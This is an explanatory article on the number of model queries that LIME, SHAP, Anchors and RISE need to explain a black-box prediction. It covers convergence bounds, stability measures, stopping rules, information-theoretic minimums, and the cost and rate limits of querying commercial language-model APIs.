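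The proportions can differ from column to column, though. In one of their experiments, the data had 10 columns and the model used only the first two, with coefficients of 10 and −10. Over 20 runs of 10,000 perturbations each, the first weight came to about 11.4 and the second to about −4.1. When the researchers reduced the kernel width from 1 to 0.53, the second weight vanished, although the model still relied on that column as much as on the first. Increasing N would not bring it back, because the weight converges to zero at that width. The researchers advise against reading much into the size of LIME's weights.

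Their later paper, *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME*, analyses the software's default version and almost any model. When the kernel is wide, the weight of column j approaches

β_j = p / (p − 1) · ( E[f | column j in the original's bin] − E[f] )

Here p is the number of bins per column, f is the model's output, and E is the average over all the perturbations LIME might draw. With the default of four bins, the weight equals the average output when the column falls in the original's bin minus the average when it falls in another. Suppose the bank's model gives perturbed applications an average repayment chance of 0.30 when income is in the lowest quarter and 0.50 when it isn't. The overall average is then 0.45, and the weight is 4/3 × (0.30 − 0.45) = −0.20. Using more queries makes the estimates of these averages more precise but doesn't make the perturbed applications more realistic.

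In this version, the kernel width has no effect on the weights for a linear model, so the vanishing column in the first paper was partly due to the simplification. The number of bins can also make a column's weight vanish. Garreau and von Luxburg explained a linear model with 10 columns, each spread evenly between −10 and 10, for an input near the middle. LIME gave clear weights with four bins, but with five, all the weights were close to zero over 100 runs of 5,000 perturbations. A column's weight is its coefficient multiplied by the difference between the average value in the input's bin and the average of the other bins' averages. That difference is zero when the input is in the middle one of five equal bins.

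For images, Garreau and Mardaoui found that if the model is smooth, LIME's weights come to resemble integrated gradients added up over each patch. Integrated gradients averages the model's gradient along a path from a blank input to the real one. Someone who has the network's parameters can compute it directly, whereas a LIME user makes about a thousand queries to estimate something similar.

### A narrower kernel uses up queries

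The kernel width generally still matters for nonlinear models. When Garreau and von Luxburg explained a model trained on wine measurements, one of the explanation's weights changed sign as they varied the width. They recommend large widths for tabular data and consider the default satisfactory. But a user who wants to explain the model's behaviour very close to one applicant has a reason to choose a small width, and most of the queries then contribute almost nothing to the explanation.

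Statisticians measure the loss from unequal weights by the effective sample size, which is the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of the squared weights. It is roughly the number of equally weighted observations that would be as informative as the weighted sample. For a table with 10 numerical columns, the default width is about 2.4, and 5,000 perturbations have an effective sample size of about 4,900. At a width of 1, it falls to about 2,800. At 0.5, it is between two and three because a few perturbations that happen to resemble the original outweigh all the others, but the user has still sent, and perhaps paid for, 5,000 queries.

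LIME uses the kernel width only when it fits the surrogate, not when it draws perturbations. Users can therefore try several widths on the same model outputs. However, a narrower kernel gives less weight to distant perturbations without producing more perturbations close to the original.

### The guarantees are far too pessimistic

The theory also gives values of N that guarantee an accurate explanation. For tables, at ordinary settings, the condition in *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* is

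N ≥ 2^15 · C² · d^7 · p^8 · e^(2/ν²) · log(8d/η) / (c^(4d) · ε²)

C is the largest output the model can give, d is the number of columns, and ν is the kernel width. The user chooses ε, the acceptable error in the whole list of weights, and η, the acceptable chance of exceeding it. The quantity c lies between 1/p and 1 and falls as the kernel narrows. For a model that outputs probabilities, with 10 columns, four bins, the default kernel width, an error of 0.1 and a 5% chance of failure, the condition gives more than 10^20 queries.

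Mardaoui and Garreau derived a similar condition for text. It grows with the ninth power of the number of different words and includes the factor e^(10/ν²). At the default width, which is 0.25 in their notation, that factor alone is about 10^69. They acknowledge that N would have to be "unreasonably large" for long documents or narrow kernels. *GLIME* (2023), which proposes a more stable version of LIME, gives a condition for coin-toss masks that grows as d^5 · 2^(4d). For 10 features, this is about 10^17 before multiplying by the remaining factors.

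These numbers are sufficient conditions, so they show that this many queries would be enough, not that LIME needs them all. They can't be necessary for words or patches, where the mask determines the query. An image with 10 patches has 1,024 masks, and sending each one once to a deterministic model is enough to calculate exactly the weights that endless sampling would approach. A condition of 10^17 queries is about 100 trillion times what is needed.

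Experiments show the same gap. Mardaoui and Garreau ran LIME 100 times, with the default 5,000 perturbations, on a review with 35 different words. They used a simple rule-based model, for which they could calculate the limiting weights, and the results clustered around those weights. The proofs show that LIME converges and to what values, but they don't help in setting a query budget.

### Measuring stability on loan data

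The practical alternative is to run LIME several times and compare the explanations. *Statistical stability indices for LIME* (Visani, Bagli and colleagues, 2020) proposed two measures for this. The Variables Stability Index (VSI) is the share of features that two explanations have in common, averaged over every pair of runs. If two explanations of seven features share five, that pair scores 5/7, or 71%. With ten runs, the average covers 45 pairs.

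The Coefficients Stability Index (CSI) compares the weights themselves. For each feature that appears in an explanation, the researchers calculate a 95% confidence interval around its weight, using a formula for weighted ridge regression. They calculate the proportion of pairs of runs whose intervals overlap, then average it over the features. Both indices range from 0 to 100.

Visani and colleagues tested the indices on 56,311 loan records from several Italian financial institutions, about 3% of which belonged to bad payers. The black box was a gradient boosting model, which adds together many small decision trees. They first reduced the data to the 20 most important features, because LIME had been uninformative with 100. Many of the weights had been small and almost all had been similar in size, so a little sampling error could change their ranking.

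For one customer whom the model had correctly classified as a good payer, they ran LIME 10 times with each of two groups of settings, asking for seven features each time. With the first settings, the indices were high, and the explanations relied mainly on the customer's credit bureau score and the absence of months with unpaid instalments. With the second, which had badly chosen values for the kernel width and the ridge penalty, the explanations were quite different from run to run. Computing the indices on a laptop took 10.23 seconds for the first settings and 11.54 seconds for the second.

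The comparison shows that settings alone can make LIME unreliable for the same customer and model. It doesn't show how often this happens in practice, since the researchers chose the bad settings deliberately and report this comparison for a single customer. The chance baseline for the VSI is 35, because two explanations that each picked seven of the 20 features at random would share 2.45 of them on average.

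The CSI has a more serious limitation for someone choosing N. Confidence intervals widen as the number of queries falls, so if the formula for them is right, the intervals from two independent runs overlap more than 99% of the time whatever N is. A user with very few queries could therefore get a high CSI just because her intervals are wide, so she also needs to look at their width.

Visani and colleagues caution that a stable explanation may not be faithful to the model. If the surrogate has the wrong form, or the bins cancel out a column's effect, LIME can return the same misleading explanation every time.

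### Deciding when to stop

Two methods try to choose the number of queries from the results instead of fixing it in advance. One is S-LIME, by Zhou, Hooker and Wang, which tests whether N is large enough. Knab and colleagues describe it as using Lasso to estimate how many samples a more stable explanation needs. Lasso adds features one at a time. If the difference between the two best candidates could easily be due to sampling error, another run might choose the other feature, so S-LIME needs more perturbations before it continues.

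This method uses queries where they affect the explanation. A prediction with one dominant feature can finish early, while one with many features of nearly equal weight may need more queries than the default. But an outsider can't know the total in advance. Two features with exactly equal weights would never separate, so in practice the user still has to set a maximum.

BayesLIME, by Slack and colleagues, estimates how many more perturbations an explanation needs to reach a chosen level of certainty. The standard error formula gives a simplified version of this estimate. Suppose a user sends 200 queries and finds that the typical gap between model and surrogate is 0.2. She wants each weight to be within 0.02 of its limit with 95% confidence, so 1.96 × 2 × 0.2 / √N must be no more than 0.02. That gives N of about 1,540, or another 1,340 queries. If she can accept an error of 0.05, she needs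 only about 250 queries in total, or 50 more.

An estimate like this gives the number of queries needed for a given precision, which LIME's original objective does not. It requires a first batch with clearly more queries than unknowns. After four queries on the spam message, the gap would be zero, and the calculation would wrongly suggest that no more were needed. The estimate also covers only the error that more queries can remove, so it cannot detect a badly chosen set of features.

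There is little evidence on which stopping method works best. Knab and colleagues found no standard procedure for evaluating LIME variants, and code was available for only about half of those they surveyed. Many papers compare a new variant only with the original LIME. Papers that include other variants often choose S-LIME or BayLIME (a different method from BayesLIME) because their code is public.

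### From one explanation to a checked one

A careful user will want to do more than run LIME once at the default settings, and the extra checks can multiply the number of queries. The table below uses the defaults for N and assumes five candidate kernel widths and a test batch of 1,000.

| What the user does | Queries |
|---|---|
| Explains one image | 1,000 |
| Explains one text or table row | 5,000 |
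| Explains one text or table row and tests the surrogate on 1,000 new perturbations | 6,000 |
| Runs LIME 10 times on one table row | 50,000 |
| Runs LIME 10 times at each of five kernel widths, with new queries each time | 250,000 |
| Runs LIME 10 times and refits the stored outputs at five kernel widths | 50,000 |
| Uses submodular pick on a table, with 1,000 rows | 5,000,000 |

The test batch is necessary because the R² reported with the explanation measures fit to the same perturbations that LIME used to choose the surrogate's weights. This hardly matters with 5,000 queries and 10 features, but with 50 queries and 40 features, R² could be high even if the surrogate were useless on any other perturbation. A separate test is therefore more important when the user has fewer queries available for it.

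Repeating LIME 10 times uses the most queries of any way to check one explanation, but a user who keeps all 50,000 outputs can fit one final surrogate to them, with about a third of the sampling error of a single run. With only 5,000 queries, she can divide them into 10 batches of 500 and compare the surrogates fitted to each batch. These surrogates will vary about three times as much as those from full runs, which she can allow for when judging the result.

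Tuning the kernel width doesn't have to take new queries either. The width affects only the weights in the fit, and the LIME package includes a function that computes an explanation from existing perturbations, outputs and distances. Calling the ordinary explanation function for each width sends a new batch of queries every time. OptiLIME, a variant that Knab and colleagues describe, searches automatically for a width that balances stability and fidelity. Dividing an image into different patches usually requires new queries, because the old perturbations hid different areas.

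The largest figure in the table comes from submodular pick, which Ribeiro and colleagues proposed for judging a whole model. By default, its sampling version explains 1,000 inputs and then selects five explanations to show the user. At 5,000 queries per explanation, that takes five million queries. The random forest that Ribeiro and colleagues timed took under 0.6 milliseconds per query, so its owner could run all five million in less than an hour.

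## Do other explanation methods need as many queries?

Most methods that explain a model from its outputs alone need queries on a similar scale to LIME's 5,000, and some need far more. SHAP, like LIME, hides parts of an input and records how the output changes. Its exact version tries every possible combination of hidden parts. Its usual version can work with a few hundred combinations, but for tabular data each one may take dozens of queries.

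### Exact Shapley values

SHAP divides the difference between the model's output for the full input and its output for an empty one among the interpretable features. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, took the rule for dividing it from cooperative game theory, where the Shapley value is a way to share a team's winnings among its members. Imagine adding the features to an empty input one at a time. A feature's Shapley value is the change in the output when that feature joins, averaged over every order in which the features could join:

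φ_j = Σ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! · [ f(S and j) − f(S) ]

Here φ_j is the Shapley value of feature j, d is the number of features, and the sum runs over every set S of features that leaves out j. |S| is the number of features in S, and f(S) is the model's output when only those features are present. The fraction is the share of all orderings of the d features in which exactly the features in S come before j.

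In the message "free prize meeting", adding "free" raises the spam filter's output by 0.7 if "prize" is already there and by 0.5 if it isn't. "Prize" comes before "free" in half of the orders in which the words can be added, so the Shapley value of "free" is 0.6. The same calculation gives 0.3 for "prize" and −0.1 for "meeting". LIME gave the same weights when it weighted all eight masks equally, but its intercept was 0.05. SHAP's intercept is the filter's output for the empty message, 0.1, so the intercept and weights add up to exactly 0.9, the filter's output for the full message.

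Lundberg and Lee call this exact match "local accuracy". They prove that Shapley values are the only weights that have this property and two others, missingness and consistency. Missingness means that a feature absent from the input gets a weight of zero. Consistency means that a feature's weight doesn't fall if the model changes so that the feature contributes at least as much as before, whichever other features are present. They write that with LIME's usual kernel and penalty, the surrogate violates local accuracy, consistency or both.

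The difference matters most when a model responds only to several features together. Suppose Garreau and Mardaoui's simple detector looks for a shape that covers five patches. LIME gives each patch a weight of about one sixteenth, while each patch's Shapley value is one fifth, because the five values must add up to the detector's full output of 1. But like LIME, Shapley values fail on the filter that flags a message containing exactly one of "invoice" and "urgent". If a message contains both words, each word raises the output by 1 when it is added first and lowers it by 1 when it is added second, so both get a Shapley value of zero.

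The exact Shapley formula uses the model's output for every set of features. With d features, this takes 2^d queries if one query per set is enough, and the same outputs can be used to compute the values of all the features. A text with 60 different words would need 2^60 queries, which is infeasible. Le Merrer and Trédan's description of the querying as virtually exhaustive therefore fits exact Shapley values better than it fits LIME.

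SHAP needs even more queries for tables, because it has to fill in the columns that a mask leaves out. Lundberg and Lee define f(S) as the model's average output over the values that the absent features might take. A user can approximate this average by filling the gaps from several real records in turn, but each mask then takes one query per record. With 100 records, a table of 10 columns takes about 102,000 queries instead of 1,024. Lundberg and Lee also suggest filling each gap with the column's average, which takes only one query per mask. This gives the right answer if the features are independent and the model is linear.

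### KernelSHAP is a form of LIME

Lundberg and Lee also proved that LIME's own procedure produces Shapley values if the user drops the complexity penalty and gives each mask the weight

π(z) = (d − 1) / [ (d choose |z|) · |z| · (d − |z|) ]

where |z| is the number of features the mask keeps and "d choose |z|" is the number of masks that keep that many. They call the resulting method KernelSHAP. The formula gives infinite weight to the full mask and the empty one, which forces the surrogate to match the model's output exactly on both. For the spam message, this exactness has a price. The surrogate is off by 0.1 on four of the other six messages, and its total squared error is 0.04, twice that of the equally weighted LIME surrogate.

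With 10 features, KernelSHAP gives a weight of 0.1 to a mask that keeps one or nine of them, and 0.0014 to a mask that keeps five. LIME's kernel for text also gives more weight to masks that keep nearly all the features, but it gives almost none to masks that keep very few.

Like LIME, KernelSHAP lets the user choose how many masks to send, and the minimum is also one more than the number of features. It gives exact Shapley values only if the user sends every mask. With a random sample, the feature weights it returns vary from run to run. The kernel gives the most finite weight to masks that keep one feature or all but one, so the user can start with those. They account for 39% of the total finite weight with 10 features (20 masks) and 22% with 60 features (120 masks).

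Shapley sampling, an older technique, draws random orders separately for each feature and uses two queries per draw. With 100 draws for each of 60 features, it takes 12,000 queries. KernelSHAP uses every output to estimate every weight, and Lundberg and Lee report that it reaches similar accuracy with fewer queries.

Someone who can only query the model can't use the versions of SHAP that need the fewest queries, because they require access to the model's internals. For a linear model with independent features, a feature's Shapley value is its coefficient times the difference between its value and its average. Calculating this takes no queries but requires the coefficients. Deep SHAP, a version for neural networks, works backwards through the network's layers, so it needs access to them.

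### What KernelSHAP cost in an audit

In *CAFÉ*, Mazhar and Galhotra (2025) measured KernelSHAP's query use in a setting where queries are limited. They study machine unlearning, which means removing the influence of particular records or features from a trained model without retraining it from scratch. An auditor checking that a feature's influence is gone may have access only to a prediction service that limits or charges for queries. Their method, also called CAFÉ, changes the feature, works out how the features that depend on it would change, and tests whether the model's predictions respond.

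A query here is one prediction for one input. CAFÉ used 6,240 to 31,200 queries to audit one feature over 240 test inputs, or 26 to 130 per input. KernelSHAP used about 2.5 million queries on the same inputs, or roughly 10,400 per input, even though the researchers set it to only 256 samples per input, which they judged enough for stable results.

At one query per sample, 240 inputs would have taken 61,440 queries, but the actual number was about 40 times higher. Most of the difference probably comes from filling the gaps in each mask with several sets of values, though querying the model both before and after unlearning may also have contributed. Comparisons between methods therefore need to account for how many queries each sample takes. At 256 samples, KernelSHAP took about twice as many queries per input as LIME does by default for a table row.

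Mazhar and Galhotra then capped the number of queries at levels from 2,500 to 100,000. At each level, they ran every method on the largest test set that fit within the cap, choosing from several sizes fixed in advance. KernelSHAP fit only at the 100,000 cap. The cap covers the whole audit rather than one explanation, and at 10,400 queries per input, 100,000 queries are enough for at most nine inputs.

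At that cap, KernelSHAP correctly ordered 60% of the pairs it ranked by influence, compared with about 50% for guessing. With a cap of 25,000 queries, CAFÉ got 91% right on one benchmark network and 88% on another. In a separate comparison with a cap of 500,000 queries, KernelSHAP covered 20 inputs and detected the remaining influence in 45% of the test models from one of the networks.

The query counts are more useful here than the accuracy figures. KernelSHAP measures how a model responds to its inputs, but the correct ranking in this audit also includes influence that passes from one feature to another before it reaches the model. More queries would not reveal that influence. CAFÉ gets this information from the auditor, who must provide a diagram of which features affect which and data for estimating those effects. CAFÉ therefore needs fewer queries partly because it uses knowledge that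 an outsider may not have.

### Anchors and RISE

*Anchors* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2018) replaced LIME's weighted sum with a rule. The *Anchors* documentation for Alibi, a software package that implements the method, describes an anchor as a set of conditions that is locally sufficient for a prediction. As long as the conditions hold, changing the rest of the input hardly ever changes the class. Suppose the spam filter flags every message that scores 0.5 or more. It flags all four versions of "free prize meeting" that contain "free", so "contains 'free'" is an anchor. Checking this takes four queries and requires only the filter's labels, not its scores.

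LIME's user chooses the number of queries and accepts whatever precision results. With Anchors, the user chooses how often the rule must hold and how sure she wants to be, and the number of queries depends on the model. If she requires a rule to hold for 95% of perturbations and every output agrees with it, she needs 59 queries to be 95% sure, because 0.95^59 is just under 0.05. If the rule actually holds for 96% of perturbations, she needs more than a thousand queries to tell it apart from one that falls just short of 95%.

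She also has to find the rule. In a text with 60 different words, a simple search for a three-word rule would test 60 single words, then 59 ways to extend the best one, then 58 ways to extend the best pair. At 59 queries for each of these 177 candidates, the search would take 10,443 queries. This total illustrates the scale and is not a default setting, and a good search would drop bad candidates after a few queries. The Alan Turing Institute, the British data science institute, says Anchors takes a lot of computation because testing a rule's precision requires extensive sampling, especially with many features. It also warns that the method may find no suitable rule if the required precision is too high.

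These queries give the user an explanation with explicit conditions for when it applies. Ribeiro and colleagues report a user study in which people who saw anchors predicted a model's behaviour on new inputs more precisely, and with less effort, than people who saw linear explanations or none. An anchor for one message also covers other messages that satisfy its conditions, provided they resemble the perturbations used to test it. For someone with a small query budget, this could partly make up for the queries needed to find the anchor.

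RISE (Randomized Input Sampling for Explanation) is a method for images. It covers the picture with N random masks, sends each result to the model, and gives every pixel the score

score(pixel) = Σ f(masked image) · mask(pixel) / (N · p)

where mask(pixel) is 1 if the mask leaves the pixel visible and 0 if it hides it, with values in between where the mask has soft edges, and p is the average share of the picture that stays visible. A pixel gets a high score if the model's output tends to be high when the pixel is visible. The user sets N, and each mask takes one query. DTU's *Optimizing masking-based XAI for enhanced interpretability of deep learning models*, a project description from the Technical University of Denmark, names the need to sample many masks, some of them potentially redundant, as a drawback of this approach. The alternative it describes is to improve the masks by back-propagation,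 which requires the inside of the network.

Averaging like this also needs more queries than LIME's regression to reach the same accuracy. In a small random sample, the share of texts with "meeting" that also contain "free" will often differ from one half. A plain average then attributes part of the effect of "free" to "meeting", while a regression corrects for the imbalance. On the spam message, the variation that affects the estimate for "meeting" has a typical size of 0.34 with averaging and 0.05 with regression. Because of the square-root rule, averaging needs about 46 times as many queries to estimate that weight equally well.

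### How much can one query reveal?

LIME and KernelSHAP solve the same mathematical problem. The user knows which features each mask kept and what the model returned, and from this she tries to work out how much each feature contributed. Karakaya and Ercetin (2026), in *The Query Channel*, a preprint from April, ask how few queries any method could need for this. They assume that

y = (sum of the weights of the features the mask keeps) + noise

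and treat the queries as a noisy communication channel. The weights are the message, the masks are the channel's inputs, and the model's outputs are the signals that arrive at the other end. Each query can carry only a limited amount of information, which engineers measure in bits. One bit is enough to settle a question with two equally likely answers.

Suppose only k of the d features matter and the user wants to know which. If she begins with no idea, she has to single out one set from "d choose k" possible ones, which takes log2(d choose k) bits. N queries that carry at most I bits each can supply no more than N · I bits. She therefore needs

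N · I ≥ log2(d choose k) ≥ k · log2(d/k)

and, dividing by I,

N ≥ k · log2(d/k) / I

The second inequality in the middle line holds because there are at least (d/k)^k ways to choose k features out of d. Finding 6 important words out of 60 requires 25.6 bits by the exact formula, and the shorter formula gives 19.9. If each query gave two bits of information, no method could reliably find the six words with fewer than 13 queries.

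A dense explanation gives a weight to every feature. If each weight lies between −B and B and the user wants it to within δ, there are about B/δ distinguishable values per weight. The whole list takes d · log2(B/δ) bits, so

N ≥ d · log2(B/δ) / I

Specifying 60 weights between −1 and 1, each to within 0.01, takes about 400 bits, or 200 queries at two bits each. Doubling the number of words to 120 doubles this requirement, but the information needed to find the 6 important words rises only from 25.6 to 31.8 bits. Karakaya and Ercetin conclude that this is why LIME, which looks for a few important features, can succeed with fewer queries than KernelSHAP needs.

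The dense bound grows in line with d only if I stays the same as features are added. In Karakaya and Ercetin's formula, a mask carries

I = ½ · log2(1 + V/σ²)

bits, where V measures how uncertain the user is about the sum of the kept weights and σ is the typical size of the noise. Adding more weights of the same size increases V, so each query carries slightly more information and the bound grows a little more slowly than d. For an output that is a probability, V can't exceed 0.25, and at a fixed noise level linear growth is a safe description.

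Their main theorem covers every possible method, including those that choose each query based on earlier outputs. If an explanation requires more bits per query than the channel can carry, the probability of error approaches 1 as the number of queries and the size of the explanation grow together. Because this result holds in the limit, a user with too few queries can still guess correctly on a small problem.

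### Tests with 12 features and with 300 queries

Karakaya and Ercetin tested the theory on an artificial model with 12 features, of which 2 mattered. They drew the two weights from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, added noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to each output, and chose the masks at random. They compared three ways to find the two features from the same outputs. An exhaustive search tried all 66 pairs and kept the one that fitted best. They used lasso to represent LIME and ordinary least squares to represent KernelSHAP, and each kept the two features with the largest weights.

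The exhaustive search went sharply from failure to success at about the number of queries where the estimated information reached 6.04 bits, the amount needed to pick one pair out of 66. Lasso needed more queries, and least squares needed the most. For a range of query budgets, therefore, the outputs contained enough information to identify the features, but the usual fitting methods still missed them.

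The stand-ins are rough. KernelSHAP weights its masks unequally, but the least squares in this test weighted them equally. The criterion is also stricter than most users would need. A method fails if it misses even one weight smaller than the noise in a single output, and about 8% of weights drawn from that bell curve are that small. Missing one would make almost no difference to a person reading the explanation.

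Exhaustive search is impractical because its computing time grows with the number of possible sets. Choosing 6 words out of 60 would require fitting about 50 million regressions. But a user could fit them on her own computer without sending more queries, so exhaustive search might still appeal to someone who pays for every query.

Karakaya and Ercetin limited themselves to 300 queries and divided a photograph of an astronaut into more and more patches. In place of a real model, they used a formula that added up the brightness of the visible parts of the face, plus noise, so they knew which patches mattered. They fitted a penalised linear regression and compared the resulting map with the true one. The match stayed close while the number of patches was well below 150, half the number of queries. It fell rapidly as the number of patches approached and passed 150, and neared zero around 300.

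Karakaya and Ercetin attribute this collapse to the information limit, but ordinary regression also fails at that point because it needs more queries than patches. If the face took up 5% of the picture, picking out its 15 patches among 300 would take about 83 bits. With about as many queries as patches, an information limit would prevent this only if each query provided less than 0.28 bits, far less than in the test with 12 features. That is possible with enough noise. In another version of the image test, where they estimated the information directly, the match got worse once the number of bits required exceeded the estimate. This evidence comes from one photograph and a very simple artificial model.

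Under either explanation, a user with 300 queries will probably get a better map from 60 large patches than from 300 small ones. LIME's default of 1,000 queries per image is plenty for an image with 50 patches, but not for one with 800.

### Is passing the threshold enough?

The theory gives a minimum number of queries. Karakaya and Ercetin present this threshold as a sharp boundary, which encourages the hope that a user can stop once she reaches it. They offer a proof that exhaustive search with random masks succeeds as the number of queries grows, whenever the explanation requires less information per query than the channel can carry.

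The problem is that their measure of information counts everything a query reveals about the weights, including their sizes, and not only which features have nonzero weights. By their formula, the most informative mask is the one that keeps all 12 features, at 3.83 bits. But its output is the sum of the two nonzero weights plus noise, which has the same distribution whichever two features have those weights. A user who sent this mask 22 times would collect 6.05 bits, just over the 6.04 she needs, but her chance of naming the right pair would still be 1 in 66.

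Random masks avoid this extreme case, but the bound can still be too low. Dividing 6.04 bits by 3.83 gives 1.6, so the bound is at least two queries. If the user fixes two masks in advance, each feature is kept in both, only the first, only the second, or neither. With twelve features and four patterns, some features must share a pattern, and no method can tell those features apart. Three masks give only eight patterns, so the user needs at least four masks.

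How strict the bound is also depends heavily on the noise, as the same example shows:

| Standard deviation of the noise | Most information in one query | Fewest queries the bound allows |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.79 bits | 8 |
| 0.1 | 3.83 bits | 2 |
| 0.01 | 7.14 bits | 1 |

Many models always return the same output for the same input, so they have no noise in the ordinary sense. Karakaya and Ercetin instead treat misfit, the part of the output that a weighted sum can't reproduce, as if it were random noise. They describe this as the worst case, in which a query carries the least information it might. But proving that a budget is too small requires knowing the most information a query could carry, because if queries carry more than in the worst case, a budget below the calculated threshold might be enough.

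The apparent noise in the spam filter example is misfit. If the surrogate had a term for "free" and "prize" appearing together, that noise would disappear and eight queries would be enough to recover the filter's formula exactly.

Misfit also behaved differently from noise in Karakaya and Ercetin's results. In one set of simulations with fewer queries than features, they added products of pairs of features to the model's output in place of noise. Lasso and ridge regression both kept making errors when these products were comparable in size to the ordinary weights. With random noise instead, both methods went from nearly always failing to nearly always succeeding as the noise fell, and Lasso tolerated more noise than ridge. The persistent errors show a limit of weighted sums, and a method that included pairs of features might have done better.

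The minimum holds despite these objections if the model is close to a weighted sum and the noise is real. Counting information about the sizes of weights can only make the minimum too low, so a user with fewer queries than the minimum has too few, and a user with more may still not have enough. The gap between a minimum of 13 queries and LIME's default of 5,000 doesn't show how many queries LIME wastes, because LIME also estimates the weights and isn't given the number of features that matter beforehand.

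### The minimum for yes-or-no answers

When a service returns only one of two hard labels and always gives the same label to the same input, we can find a minimum number of queries by counting, without the theory of noisy channels. N queries can produce at most 2^N different sequences of labels, even if the user chooses each query after seeing the previous label. Each sequence can lead her to only one conclusion, and there are 50,063,860 ways to choose 6 features out of 60. Because 2^25 is about 33.6 million and 2^26 is about 67.1 million, any method that always identifies the right six needs at least 26 queries.

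The chance of identifying the right set falls quickly below that number of queries. If every set of six is equally likely, a user with 20 queries can be right at most 2% of the time. If the model instead returned a probability rounded to two decimals, the minimum would fall to four queries, because each answer would have 101 possible values and 101^4 is more than 50 million.

Finding the explanation in 26 queries would require nearly every query to split the remaining possibilities in half, which masks often can't do. Suppose a filter flags a message only if it contains all six of certain words. A random mask that keeps each word with probability 1/2 keeps all six with probability 1/64, so the label is nearly always "not spam". Each such query gives at most 0.12 bits of information, so a user who sent only random masks would need more than 200 queries.

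If she knew that the filter required all six words, she could use far fewer queries. She could hide the first half of the message and see whether the label changed. If it did, at least one of the six words would be in that half, and she could keep narrowing the range until she had found the first of them. Finding each word this way takes at most six queries, so finding all six takes at most 36. But if the filter flagged any message containing at least one of the six words, hiding the first half would usually leave one of them visible and the label unchanged. She would need a different search, and finding out which kind of filter she had would also take queries.

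## What does a service interface take away?

A customer of a commercial language model can buy LIME's default 5,000 queries for somewhere between 25 cents and 75 dollars, depending mainly on the model and how much text it writes in reply. Other restrictions are harder to pay her way around. The provider may return a label where LIME works best with a probability, or replace the model before she has finished. Each restriction interferes with a different step of LIME:

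| Restriction | What LIME can no longer do | Does more money help? |
|---|---|---|
| Prices and rate limits | Send all N perturbations without counting them | Yes, if the provider sells queries |
| Hard labels | Measure how far each perturbation moves the output | No, if the same input always gets the same label |
| Random answers | Learn the model's output for a mask from one query | Yes, because more queries average out the randomness |
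| Inputs the user cannot edit | Turn every mask into an input | No |
| Changes to the model | Treat all N outputs as coming from one function | Only if the provider keeps a fixed version |
| No training data | Choose bins and realistic values for a table | Sometimes, if similar data are for sale |

### The price of one explanation

Suppose a company uses a language model to sort complaints into urgent and routine, and a manager wants to know why the model marked a 1,000-token complaint as urgent. Providers charge by the token, which is a word or part of a word. LIME keeps about half the words in each query on average, so 5,000 queries contain about 5,000 × 500 = 2.5 million tokens. Anthropic's *Pricing* lists Claude Opus 5.5 at $4 per million input tokens, so sending the perturbations costs about $10.

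The answers cost $20 per million tokens, so one-word answers of five tokens each, 25,000 tokens in total, cost 50 cents. But many current models generate reasoning before they answer. If the provider charged for 200 tokens of reasoning per query as output, that would add $20, twice the price of sending the complaint. According to Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility*, reasoning is on by default for Claude 5 models. OpenAI's *Changelog* notes that customers cannot turn it off for GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026.

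The same calculation with the prices that OpenAI listed that month gives a wide range:

| Model | Price per million tokens (input / output) | 5,000 queries with five-token answers | With 200 tokens of reasoning per query |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 or GPT-6 Luna | $0.10 / $0.50 | $0.26 | $0.76 |
| GPT-6 Sol | $2 / $10 | $5.25 | $15.25 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $4 / $20 | $10.50 | $30.50 |
| GPT-6 Astra | $10 / $50 | $26.25 | $76.25 |

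These figures assume that the complaint has the same number of tokens for every model. They also leave out the instructions for sorting complaints, which must be sent in full with every query. Instructions of 100 tokens would add 500,000 input tokens, or $2 on Opus 5.5. Both providers discount text that a customer sends repeatedly, but this would save little on the complaint itself, because LIME removes different words each time.

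Both companies offer a 50% discount on batches, which are large sets of requests that the provider processes when it has capacity. LIME suits batches well because it generates all its perturbations before querying the model. A method that uses earlier outputs to choose its next queries, as Anchors does when searching for a rule, would have to wait for each batch to finish before preparing the next.

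The checks described earlier cost proportionally more. Running LIME ten times on the complaint costs $105 on Opus 5.5 at the ordinary price, without reasoning. Running submodular pick on 1,000 complaints would cost about $10,500.

### How long the customer has to wait

Rate limits restrict how many requests or tokens a customer can send in a given time. In Anthropic's *Rate limits*, the lowest standard limits for Opus 5.5 are 4,000 requests and 2 million input tokens per minute. The complaint needs 5,000 requests and 2.5 million tokens, so by either limit the queries take at least 75 seconds. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives customers in the lowest tier 5,000 requests and 1 million tokens per minute, so the same queries take at least two and a half minutes.

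The actual wait may be longer. Anthropic describes its limits as maximums and does not guarantee them, and it may start new customers on lower ones. It also restricts how quickly a customer's usage can grow, so an account that normally sends few queries may get errors if it suddenly sends 5,000. Batches are exempt from that restriction.

Even so, speed has become a much smaller problem. An earlier edition of Anthropic's *Rate limits*, from the time of the Claude 3 models, listed one tier with limits of 5 requests per minute and 300,000 tokens per day. At that daily limit, the same 2.5 million tokens would have taken more than eight days.

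Anthropic also caps monthly spending at $500 in its Start tier, $1,000 in Build and $200,000 in Scale. The Start cap covers 47 explanations of the complaint at $10.50 each. The customer must then wait until the first of the next month unless Anthropic raises her limit. Submodular pick would need the Scale tier or a special arrangement.

All this helps only when the provider sells queries. The refused loan applicant can't buy 5,000 decisions from the bank, and a Facebook user can't pay to see which advertisements 5,000 versions of herself would get. They face a fixed limit on queries, even though each one may cost almost nothing to compute.

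### Why providers limit queries

Every query uses computing capacity that another customer could have used. Anthropic says its limits are meant to manage capacity and reduce misuse, and that they also help share resources fairly and keep customers from overspending by accident. It starts new customers on low limits partly to guard against fraud. OpenAI says it sets limits to keep access fair and reliable.

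Security researchers also worry that queries can be used to copy a model. Magara, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CUTPURSE*, describe model extraction as building a surrogate that agrees with a black box on inputs the surrogate has not seen. A good copy undermines the confidentiality of the original and can help an attacker prepare further attacks on it. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI mentions copying in its explanation of rate limits, so it would be a mistake to attribute those limits to it. Still, a provider worried about copying has a reason to restrict both the number of answers and the amount of information in each.

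LIME resembles copying a model because both send chosen inputs to the model and fit a second model to the outputs. The main difference is that a copy should agree with the original on any customer's input, while a LIME surrogate only has to agree on altered versions of one input. So the surrogate for "free prize meeting" would be nearly useless to someone trying to build a rival spam filter.

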